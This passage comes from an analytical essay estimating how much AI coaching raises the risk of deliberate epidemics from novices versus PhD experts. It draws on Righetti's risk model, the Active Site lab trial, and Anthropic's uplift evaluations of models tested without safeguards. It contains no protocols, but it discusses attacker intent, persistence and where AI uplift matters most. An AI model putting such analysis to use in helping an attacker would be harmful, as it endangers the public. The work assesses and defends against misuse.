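PhDs' laboratory success rate starts at 20%, so AI can multiply it by five at most. Even at that limit, non-experts add more risk under Righetti's other assumptions. That changes only if intent also stays the same, in which case experts add slightly more risk, even when their attacks are no worse than anyone else's.

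The estimated gain for PhDs is more doubtful. The imagined trial would give its participants three months, a budget of $100,000 and payment for success, so most of them would presumably stay to the end. But Righetti estimates that only 32% of real attackers who put in a month would reach three. If the trial's result applied only to that 32%, the average gain across all attempts would be about 3 percentage points. That discount is probably too large, because people who continued beyond three months would do better than the trial's participants, and early progress with an AI coach might persuade more people to carry on. Still, Righetti raises the whole group's chance of success from 1% to 11%, which seems too generous. With a 3-point gain and unchanged intent, PhDs and non-experts would add the same amount of risk.

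Righetti gives experts more weight by assuming that a PhD is ten times as likely as a graduate to attempt an attack. If PhDs were only as likely as graduates to attempt one, the break-even figure would be about 70 instead of seven.

With his inputs, the non-experts' advantage in numbers also shrinks quickly. There are 1,470 non-experts for every PhD, but PhDs are more likely to try, so at the baseline intent rates there are only 58 non-expert attempts for every PhD attempt. AI coaching then raises the overall success rate by 13.4 percentage points for a PhD who tries and by an average of 0.78 points for a non-expert who tries, a ratio of 17 to one. Dividing 58 by 17 gives the figure of 3.4, so non-experts still account for more of the added successes, but changing any one of several guesses could erase that margin.

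### Reviews and other forecasts

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the estimate and gave their own numbers. Their combined median for the baseline was 0.1% a year (range 0.01% to 1%), rising to 0.6% with AI coaching (range 0.1% to 3.3%). The median for deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 with AI coaching. Righetti reasonably describes these results as similar to his own, given how wide the ranges are.

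The reviewers had read a draft containing his reasoning and numbers before they answered, so some of their agreement may come from anchoring. He acknowledges this and says he sought out experts with different views. Answers varied so much that some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap.

The reviewers gave Righetti less support on the points that matter most for the split between the three groups, so agreement with his total doesn't imply agreement about how much each group contributes. The median expert thought coaching would increase the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, which is less than a fivefold increase, whereas Righetti estimated an elevenfold one. One reviewer considered increasing the intent rates but decided this was too speculative, and two others raised the same point. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought the chance of a virus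 taking off should differ between the groups, whereas Righetti used the same value for all three.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger survey, conducted for a 2025 study. The survey asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for their overall estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, without showing them this model. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists in a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

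Another of the survey's conditions, closer to Righetti's, was that AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. The median expert put the risk in that case at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies adopted safeguards against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In Righetti's model, raising graduates' laboratory success alone by 50 percentage points gives a risk of about 1.7%. That is more than ten times his baseline, while the survey's median only quadrupled. Part of the reason may be that the survey covered every human-caused epidemic, including laboratory accidents and attacks by states, which AI help for novices would hardly affect. The absolute increases are closer, at roughly 1.6 percentage points in his model and 0.95 in the survey.

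The survey is only a partly independent check. Righetti used its answers as evidence for several of his inputs, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended his five superforecasters partly because they had given good answers in it. He says, however, that he did not know the survey's baseline figure when he made his estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later exercise, in which forecasters responded to Active Site's randomised trial of AI help with laboratory work. Most slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Righetti's model gives almost the same answer. Multiplying both non-expert groups' baseline laboratory success by five,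 with no change for PhDs or in anyone's intent, raises the total from 8.1 to 16.4 releases per 1,000 years. The total rises much less than fivefold because experts account for most of the baseline.

Newer risk models offer little to compare with this estimate's split of expected harm between novices and experts. Anterola and colleagues let the chance of success at each stage depend on the type of attacker, which accounts for the fact that people who do well at one stage tend to do well at the next. But they give no values for the number of biological attacks or the harm from each, so their model produces no such split. They also point out that automation may turn some physical obstacles into problems of information, which AI can help with more easily. That would raise the limit on how much novices could gain from AI.

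The closest thing to a contrary result comes from computer security. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine attack scenarios and found that the AI capabilities available at the time increased the risk in seven of them. AI did not consistently help low-skilled attackers more than highly skilled ones, or the reverse. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed, and none dominated. Low-skilled people already carry out many successful cyberattacks, so AI has less room to increase the number of attackers than it does with biological weapons. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that AI generally adds most of its risk through novices.

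## How much AI raises the ability of novices and experts

Righetti only assumed the 10-point gain in graduates' laboratory success. A trial that tested novices in a real laboratory in 2025, on which he was a senior author, found a much smaller gain, if any. That trial is still the best evidence on novices, but the models used in it are now more than a year old.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half came from biological subjects, about a third from other technical subjects, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. They worked alone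 in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions.

Active Site randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, without their safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, but Active Site registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group anyone was in.

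The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The difference of −1.4 percentage points is a very rough estimate because only nine people succeeded. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 points. AI may have helped people somewhat or hindered them, but a 10-point gain looks unlikely for those models under those conditions.

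So few people finished that the trial had much less statistical power than planned. Its designers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rate without AI was 6.6%. From that baseline, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true rise to about 12% as statistically significant, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues later pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They predicted that AI would make success at a hypothetical "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the same model gives 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6% baseline, 1.32 would mean a gain of about two percentage points, and the top of the interval a gain of about nine.

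There were other signs that AI helped. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The lead across steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who got stuck early also counted as missing every later step of the task. Still, a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, so getting further in the same time might eventually lead to more successes.

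The results surprised most of the 77 forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute had asked to predict them. Their median predictions were 27% success with AI and 12% without. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40% and 30%, while superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%. The subgroups were small, so this ranking is uncertain, but it is a reason to be careful with specialists' guesses about success rates, including some used in Righetti's estimate. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

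### Hands-on skill or bad advice

The result may be weak because laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody can pick up from text, or because the models gave bad advice. Better models would fix the bad advice but might do little for people who lack the practical skill.

Some of the participants' behaviour fits the first explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. But participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model could have analysed a photograph of their work. However, neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells.

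Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found stronger evidence for bad advice as an explanation. With other researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reviewed the AI group's conversations and lab notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 participants as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

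The 41% is probably too high for everyone, because people who found a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. If it applied to all 60 participants who requested materials, about 25 would have succeeded at this task instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and give better answers to badly written questions. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger gain, though this was only one task, and completing the whole sequence also required success at two others.

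### Planning exercises and written tests

Studies of written plans have found much more uplift, even with models from the same period. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others could also use Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used the Claude 4 models, which were also available in the Active Site trial, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic says a similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, and attributes the change to better models.

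Anthropic also ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic tasks. Participants with a version of Claude did no better than those with the internet alone. Everyone did surprisingly well, which left AI little room to help, and Anthropic took this as a hint that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many people thought. The Active Site trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group grew cells. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, so success at basic tasks is a poor guide to success at a long series of harder ones.

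Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, again with mid-2025 models. Ten people without a technical background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer tasks, each person working under only one of these conditions. Overall, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. The paper's headline figure is that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but the interval given for it, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio.

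On one virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result does not show that novices with AI would match experts who also use it.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so novices sometimes missed correct answers that the model could have given them. On a task where everyone received the key scientific paper, AI made no clear difference. The group with AI scored 53.4% and the group without AI scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper had already supplied most of what AI would have found. AI seems to help most by giving people knowledge, which is what written tests mainly measure.

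### Which results measure Δs

Δs is the rise in the share of attempts that get through every step, which a written test does not measure. Someone who answers three times as many questions correctly is not necessarily three times as likely to complete an attack, because steps the test doesn't cover may still stop them.

Planning exercises come closer, but their scores can improve a great deal while Δs stays at zero. Suppose a plan has ten mistakes, each of which would make it fail. If a model helps the planner remove eight of them, the plan is much better, but anyone who followed it exactly would still fail. However, people in a laboratory can notice a mistake and try again, so a flawed plan does not always lead to a failed attempt. Planning scores can therefore overstate or understate Δs.

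Laboratory trials give the most direct evidence about Δs because they are the only one of the three that counts completed work. But the Active Site trial measured only the laboratory part of s, which Righetti treats separately from the operational part. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. It also paid participants to attend, and 84% came to nearly every session, whereas real attackers might give up much sooner.

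On the other hand, Righetti points out that the trial measured the model and the user's skill together, in his own reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Participants may have been slow to learn to use AI well, and other people often need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

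The trial's result also has to be converted before it can go into Righetti's risk model, because the baseline success rates differ. Righetti assumed that 1% of graduates would succeed in the laboratory without AI, while 6.6% of the trial's internet group completed its easier sequence. If the ratio of 1.42 carries over, graduates' success rate rises from 1% to 1.42%. If the pooled analysis's gain of about two percentage points carries over instead, the rate rises to about 3%, an increase nearly five times as large.

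Suppose other non-experts gain in proportion and nobody's intent changes. With the ratio of 1.42, AI would add about 0.9 releases per 1,000 years through non-experts, and PhDs would add as many if their laboratory success rose from 20% to 23%. With the two-point gain, AI would add about 4.2 through non-experts, and PhDs would add as many if their success rose to 34%. Righetti's scenario had assumed 40% for PhDs. PhDs could therefore easily account for most of the added risk on the 2025 evidence, but whether they do depends on how much AI helps them.

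### Trials with trained people

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI help for experts comparable to Active Site's trial of novices. Most of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic tested PhD biologists with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and ran further exercises with Claude Mythos 5 in June. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September. All the exercises were on paper.

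| Model | People using it | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 PhD biologists | 6 with the internet only; 10 with an older model | 4.3 critical failures per plan out of a possible 18; 6.6 with the older model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 7 PhD chemists | 3 with the internet only | Moderate uplift on a rating scale |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3 teams with a general biologist | 3 teams with a specialist, also using the model | Two of the general teams beat every specialist team |
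| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 3 teams with a general biologist | 2 teams with a specialist, also using the model | Specialists slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart |

The April trial is the clearest evidence that a current model helps trained people. The biologists had 16 hours to write a full plan for making a known virus, and those with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than the internet group. But even the best plan had two critical failures, each enough to make the procedure fail. Anthropic adds that even a perfect plan would be difficult to carry out. AI working without a human averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it, so a general doctorate in biology apparently added little to what the model could do alone.

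These groups are too small for fine distinctions. In an earlier trial, biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the 6.6 averaged by those using its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours and the later groups had three, which could also explain the difference.

In the team exercises, which tested something slightly different, each team paired a biologist with a specialist in using AI. Their task was defensive, protecting a crop from an imagined engineered disease. In June, graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. The teams did it in 16 hours. No team worked without the model, so the time saved is a judgement rather than a measurement. Time saved is also not the same as Δs, although speed could raise the success rate of people who would otherwise run out of time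 or patience.

Based on the June tests, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success." This is a worrying claim about Δs for experts, but Anthropic did not quantify it. Anthropic also judged that the model could not replace most forms of world-class expertise, because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors.

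The evidence on who gains most is mixed. In April, several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought the model helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. In the June tests, however, the model did better on scientific tasks the more expertise its user had. In September, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors. A group of Anthropic's STEM fellows produced plans that graders rated only marginally feasible, and the fellows said they had needed their subject knowledge to ask useful questions.

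These observations are compatible if gains depend both on how much a person has to learn and on their ability to recognise a bad answer. A complete beginner has the most to learn but cannot judge the answers, while a leading specialist can judge them but has less to learn. The largest gains may then go to people in between, such as a biologist working outside their own specialty. That would complicate the argument from numbers, which divides people only into novices and experts. This middle group is much smaller than the population of science graduates but much larger than the number of specialists in any one field.

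### Why expert uplift is hard to measure

Novices are fairly easy to study because they all start with little relevant skill, whereas experts differ widely. Someone who has just finished a doctorate and someone with 20 years of laboratory experience may both count as experts, so a difference between two small groups can easily reflect who happened to be in them rather than AI's effect. One remedy is to test each expert twice, once with AI and once without, and compare the two results. The two tasks must then be equally difficult but different enough that practice on one doesn't help with the other.

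Righetti lists other obstacles in his post for METR. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices. Success is harder to define when experts are designing something new rather than following an established procedure, and research with possible harmful uses needs closer oversight. He thinks researchers can overcome these problems but should start trying out study designs now.

Experts' success rates also have a ceiling. If 90% of experts can already do a task, even a perfect model can add only 10 percentage points, and a trial might miss the improvement. Anthropic had this problem when it tested Mythos Preview. Experts could already produce credible plans, so Anthropic could learn little about the model from whether their plans were feasible, and it relied mainly on the experts' ratings of how much the model had helped. Their median rating was 2 out of 4, meaning the model saved them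 meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. The median was the same for the biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1. Of the three chemistry experts who rated that model, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero.

The ceiling is less of a problem on harder tasks, but even a large gain would be difficult to detect. A simple trial with two groups would need about 290 experts in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30%. The trial with PhD biologists had 12 in one group and six in the other. In an outside review of the tests on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that Anthropic's judgement may have rested on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry.

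Small gains among novices are hard to detect too. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%, yet in Righetti's model that rise would double the number of graduates able to make a virus. Developers can test for large novice gains more easily than for expert gains, which is a practical reason for a novice threshold. But a trial of a few hundred people could miss increases that matter in a population of 20 million.

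### Newer models

Models have improved considerably since the Active Site trial. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology test where experts averaged about 22%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with mid-2025 models scored 27.7% on a version of the same test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having passed the company's lowest weapons tier but not the higher tier for novel weapons. This judgement about novices draws on written tests and planning exercises, and does not mean that novices have completed the laboratory work with the model's help.

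The newest results are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of two further exercises, each with 16 participants. Most of them said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team of specialists. Anthropic again decided that the model had not passed the higher tier. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that it is unclear what result would have changed the decision, and he doubts that this kind of testing will catch a dangerous step in advance.

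The estimate of 15 days cannot be compared with June's 72.5 because the tasks were different, so the two figures don't show that the newer model saves less time. The rise from 8.4 to 15 also doesn't mean that anyone's chance of success nearly doubled.

The 2026 results are a better guide than the Active Site trial to what models know and how well they help people plan. They do not replace the trial's estimate of how many novices complete laboratory work, since nobody seems to have published a larger or more recent trial of that kind. The gain for novices is probably higher now than it was in 2025, because many of the earlier failures came from bad advice. The forecasters' 7% for a 2026 repeat may well be too low, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that models' test scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected. But there is still no good evidence that AI gives novices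 the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario.

Another trial could narrow this down fairly quickly. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its experiment, and Righetti proposes repeating such trials about every six months, alongside the faster tests that developers run before each release. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti thinks the main obstacle to running more is finding people who can organise them, not money.

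## The objection that few people want to do it

Even a large rise in novices' success rate would add little harm if hardly any novices attempted an attack. The argument from numbers assumes that novices are not much less likely than experts to intend one. Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is the gap between what AI makes possible and what dangerous people would do, and he says he has rarely seen anyone raise it.

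### Reasons to expect few attempts

Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, according to Righetti, who draws on terrorism research and his own interviews. Many want publicity for a cause, which bombings or assassinations can provide with much less work. A contagious agent would also threaten the attackers' own side, and Righetti points out that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards non-contagious weapons. He cites the terrorism scholars Gary Ackerman and Lauren Pinson, who found that lone actors typically stick to simpler plots.

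Amodei adds some reasons why disturbed individuals, the unskilled people who might gain most from AI, may not attempt a biological attack. Such an attack could well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and does not suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. It would also take months, even with an AI model explaining every step, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

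In Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people don't want to do it. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University likewise argues that experts' skills do not imply any wish to use a biological weapon. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

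Sceptics about AI and biological weapons usually make a different argument. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) treated malicious intent as the first in a chain of steps, but based their case on the later ones. They argued that information alone does not provide laboratories, materials or practical skill, and that studies had not shown significant uplift. Newer models have made their findings on uplift out of date, but that has no bearing on whether intent is rare.

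Some people do want mass death, however. Righetti lists doomsday cults, people who think humanity should stop reproducing, and extreme environmentalists. He also cites a 2018 study in which Torres found online communities openly discussing the use of pathogens. Someone acting alone may also have few allies to protect. Amodei replies that the motives of disturbed people can change for no apparent reason, and that ideological terrorists often put great time and effort into an attack. He adds that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once." That is true of any catastrophe, however unlikely, so he still needs to estimate how often the motive would arise.

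### Two meanings of "binding constraint"

One version of the objection is that intent, rather than skill, limits the number of attacks. This could mean only that very few people want to attack, or it could mean that extra skill would make no difference. The second claim is much stronger and does not follow from the first.

In the earlier example, 100 of a million people are able to carry out an attack and 100 are willing. In a product model, ability and willingness are unrelated, so the factors multiply. In a scarcest-factor model, the number of attackers is the size of the smaller group. The table shows the expected number of people who are both able and willing when AI makes ten times as many people able, first with 100 willing people and then with only one.

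| | Able | Willing | Product model | Scarcest-factor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| With AI | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Without AI, one willing person | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| With AI, one willing person | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

In the product model, AI multiplies the danger by ten no matter how few people are willing to attack. When fewer people are willing, the total danger and the harm that AI adds are both smaller, but the proportional increase is the same. In the scarcest-factor model, AI adds nothing in either case.

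The scarcest-factor model gives this answer because it assumes that everyone who is willing is already able. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods of analysing AI risk, describes Karnofsky's concern in almost the opposite way, with the willing and the able as two groups that overlap little or not at all and that AI could bring together. If none of the 100 willing people were able at first, and AI made 900 more people able at random, the expected number of people who were both would rise from zero to 0.09, the same absolute gain as in the product model.

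Righetti's figures for science graduates also count against the scarcest-factor model, at least for the whole group. He estimates that 20 million graduates make about 0.6 attempts a year and that 52,000 of them could succeed. If everyone who tried were among those 52,000, graduates would release a virus about 0.6 times a year. He puts the chance that a release takes off at 20%, so they would cause an epidemic about every eight years. No such deliberate epidemic has happened, so either willing graduates are much rarer than he estimates or most of them lack the ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* supports the second explanation, since it concludes that expertise and physical execution still constrain lone actors. But that conclusion also implies that willing people might fail even with good advice.

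The scarcest-factor model better describes a specialist who has the skills and a laboratory and lacks only the wish to attack. More advice might make such a person somewhat more likely to succeed, but a change of mind would matter far more. The model also fits an impulsive person who would give up within weeks, whatever help was available. The product model fits a large and varied population in which at least some willing people are patient and well funded but unskilled.

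A similar disagreement arises over the steps of an attack. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns an AI model for biology, describes a chain of seven steps that begins with intention. According to that paper, Peppin and colleagues held that a biological AI tool must affect the chain on its own to add meaningful risk. The paper disputes this using a mathematical result from Sandberg and Nelson (2020). If attackers and attacks follow a power law, in which a few extreme cases dominate, then making several steps easier raises the chance of success. AI can therefore add risk without supplying the motive, though not through a person who has no motive at all, because the chances of completing each step are multiplied together and one of them would be zero.

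### Patience

Researchers can roughly quantify the part of the objection about patience. Righetti estimated how long attackers would keep going from 13 past plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 14 other lone-actor plots, records of how terrorists prepared, and a survey. As a sanity check, he looked at how quickly people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. The sources are roughly consistent with a pattern in which half of the remaining people drop out each time the duration doubles. At that rate, 16% of those who put in one month would reach six months (90% range 7% to 40%), and 4% would reach two years.

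These data are biased in both directions. Many recorded plots ended in arrest, and the plotters might otherwise have continued for longer. But people who lost interest after a few weeks probably never entered the records.

Dropping out matters because the chance of success grows with time. In the survey, the median estimate of a graduate's chance of making a virus was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Righetti combined these answers with the dropout rates and found that people who persist for at least six months account for 85% of the successes predicted for STEM graduates.

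Impatience therefore limits how much AI can raise novices' success rate. On these figures, only 8% of graduates who start would continue for a year. Even if AI made all of them succeed, the success rate among all who start would rise by only about seven percentage points, less than the ten in Righetti's scenario. If AI helped only those who last at least six months, about two-thirds of them would have to succeed for a ten-point rise. Righetti concludes that AI would probably have to help people who now stop after three to six months, which he calls a comparatively high threshold.

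AI could do that by making the work faster. In an example from Righetti's appendix, ten people are willing to work on an attack for at least a month, and two of them would continue for three. One month gives a 10% chance of success and three months give 50%, so the expected number of successes is 8 × 10% + 2 × 50%, or 1.8. If AI lets people fit three months of attempts into one, all ten have a 50% chance and the expected number rises to five. All the extra successes come from the eight less patient people. A model that gave better advice but saved no time might help them much less.

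An estimate can also count impatience twice. Righetti's success rates already allow for people who quit after the first month, so using those rates and also lowering the intent rate because few people would work for six months subtracts the same people again. It would be fair to lower the intent rate for people who would not last the first month.

He assumes all three groups are equally persistent. PhDs who expect to succeed might keep going longer, which would increase their share of the danger.

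### Estimates of the intent rate

Nobody can directly observe how many people would attempt such an attack, so Righetti estimated the number using four indirect methods. The figures below are attempts per million people per year.

| Method | Estimate | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Past plots | 0.01 for graduates | Rough central estimate |
| Other rare violence | 0.1 | Rough central estimate |
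| Extremist beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Survey, graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Upper bound |
| Survey, PhDs | 1 to 100 | Upper bound |
| Rates used in the model | 0.3 for PhDs, 0.03 for graduates, 0.01 for others | Final judgement |

For past plots, he used a database of 48 cases of individuals pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, of which 13 did not involve toxins. At least half of the individuals whose education was recorded had a degree. Some of these people would not have chosen a contagious agent even if they could have made one, but the records probably miss other attempts, and he assumed that the two errors roughly cancel out.

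For the estimate from beliefs, he guessed from the sizes of online communities that about 450,000 American adults hold views that could justify an epidemic. He then estimated how many of them hold the violent version of those views, how many of that group would act in a given year, and how many who acted would choose a pandemic. The median result was one attempt every ten years among all American adults, with a 90% range from more than one a year to fewer than one a century. He treats this estimate as a lower bound because it leaves out people without an ideology.

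In the survey, by contrast, a few respondents gave rates as high as one person in a thousand. He found these rates absurd and suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question. The highest survey figure for graduates is five million times the lowest belief-based figure.

One of the central estimates also appears to contain a mistake. In the appendix, Righetti counts 32 known plots to assassinate American presidents since the Second World War. With an average adult population of about 175 million, that is one plot a year for every 400 million adults, or 0.0025 per million. The main text instead gives 32 plots for every 400 million, which is the source of the table's 0.1. The graduates' rate of 0.03 is between the main text's two central estimates, but it would be higher than both if the appendix's figure were used.

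A comparison with mass shootings also makes 0.03 look high. Righetti's appendix puts public mass shootings in the United States at about one per 66 million adults per year, or 0.015 per million. He thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than these shootings, yet his rate for graduates is twice as high. However, he says that databases may miss many attempts, and an attempt in his sense could be a month of fruitless work, while a recorded shooting is a completed attack.

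His three rates together imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or roughly 80 in 30 years. That is far more than the 13 recorded cases but not impossible, since about half of those people would have given up within two months, perhaps unnoticed, and only about six would have lasted a year. Public records can also be incomplete. For one toxin, they list about one incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

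The appendix itself concludes that the rate is much lower, at one attempt per billion people per year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in five billion. At that rate, the world's 20 million graduates would make one attempt every 50 years, compared with one every 20 months at the rate in the main text.

If every group's intent rate were 30 times lower, the added risk would be 30 times lower, which is a reason to worry less about the whole problem. The split between groups would not change, as in the toy case. But if only the non-experts' rates were 30 times lower, and AI did not affect intent, PhDs would add about nine times as much risk as non-experts, which would undermine the argument from numbers.

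### Are experts less willing or more willing?

Two of the main sources for the argument seem to disagree about how skill relates to motive. Amodei suspects that people with the skill for such an attack are less likely than others to want to carry one out, whereas under Righetti's rates PhDs are ten times as likely as graduates to attempt one.

Amodei and Righetti may be talking about different things. Amodei's claim is mostly about who wants to kill large numbers of people, while Righetti's rate covers only those who spend at least a month trying to do it with a virus they make themselves. Someone might want to kill many people but never consider this method, or might dismiss it as hopeless. Righetti's reasons for giving PhDs a higher rate are about the method. PhDs are more aware that it exists, and someone who expects a 20% chance of success after three months is more likely to try than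 someone who expects a 1% chance after a year.

Both can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one PhD in a million wants mass death and 30% of those would try this method in a given year, which makes 0.3 attempts per million PhDs. Suppose also that ten graduates in a million want mass death but only 0.3% of those would try, which makes 0.03 attempts per million graduates. PhDs are then a tenth as likely as graduates to want mass death but ten times as likely to attempt it.

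If an AI model made the method look as feasible to graduates as it does to PhDs, and perceived feasibility were the only reason PhDs try more often, 30% of the willing graduates would try. The attempt rate among graduates would rise a hundredfold, to 3 per million. The rise would be much smaller if PhDs try more often for other reasons, such as having a laboratory or thinking about pathogens every day.

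Righetti's current attempt rates therefore contradict the assumption that intention is not much rarer among novices, but the assumption might be true of the wish to attack. The evidence about that wish is poor. Four of his reviewers thought that people with technical training were less likely to become radicalised, for example because they are better off, while two argued the opposite. One suggested that personality types common among high-level scientists might make them more susceptible. Most respondents to his survey expected far more attempts from PhDs than from graduates, but they were asked about attempts, so their answers do not show who wants to attack.

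Amodei expects that if AI removed the skill barrier, a substantial number of people with the motive but less ability would start to carry out attacks, as already happens with crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings. Testing this prediction would help to settle the matter, but nobody can do so safely in advance. School shootings do show that some unskilled people want to kill, but a shooting is quick, and the attacker can choose the victims.

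### Whether greater skill would create more intent

If people avoid these weapons partly because they expect to fail, the intent rate is not fixed. Righetti explored this by varying graduates' laboratory success rate and intent rate, first separately and then together. The right-hand column is calculated from his rounded inputs.

| Change, for graduates only | Deaths per year from all groups | Releases added per 1,000 years |
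|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success rises from 1% to about 10% | Below 10,000 | 14 |
| Intent rises from 0.03 to 1 per million | Below 33,000 | 50 |
| Both | Above 100,000 | 518 |

The combined change adds about eight times as many releases as the two separate changes put together, because there are more willing people and a larger share of them can succeed. If AI has both effects, a risk estimate that counts only the gain in skill will miss most of the increase.

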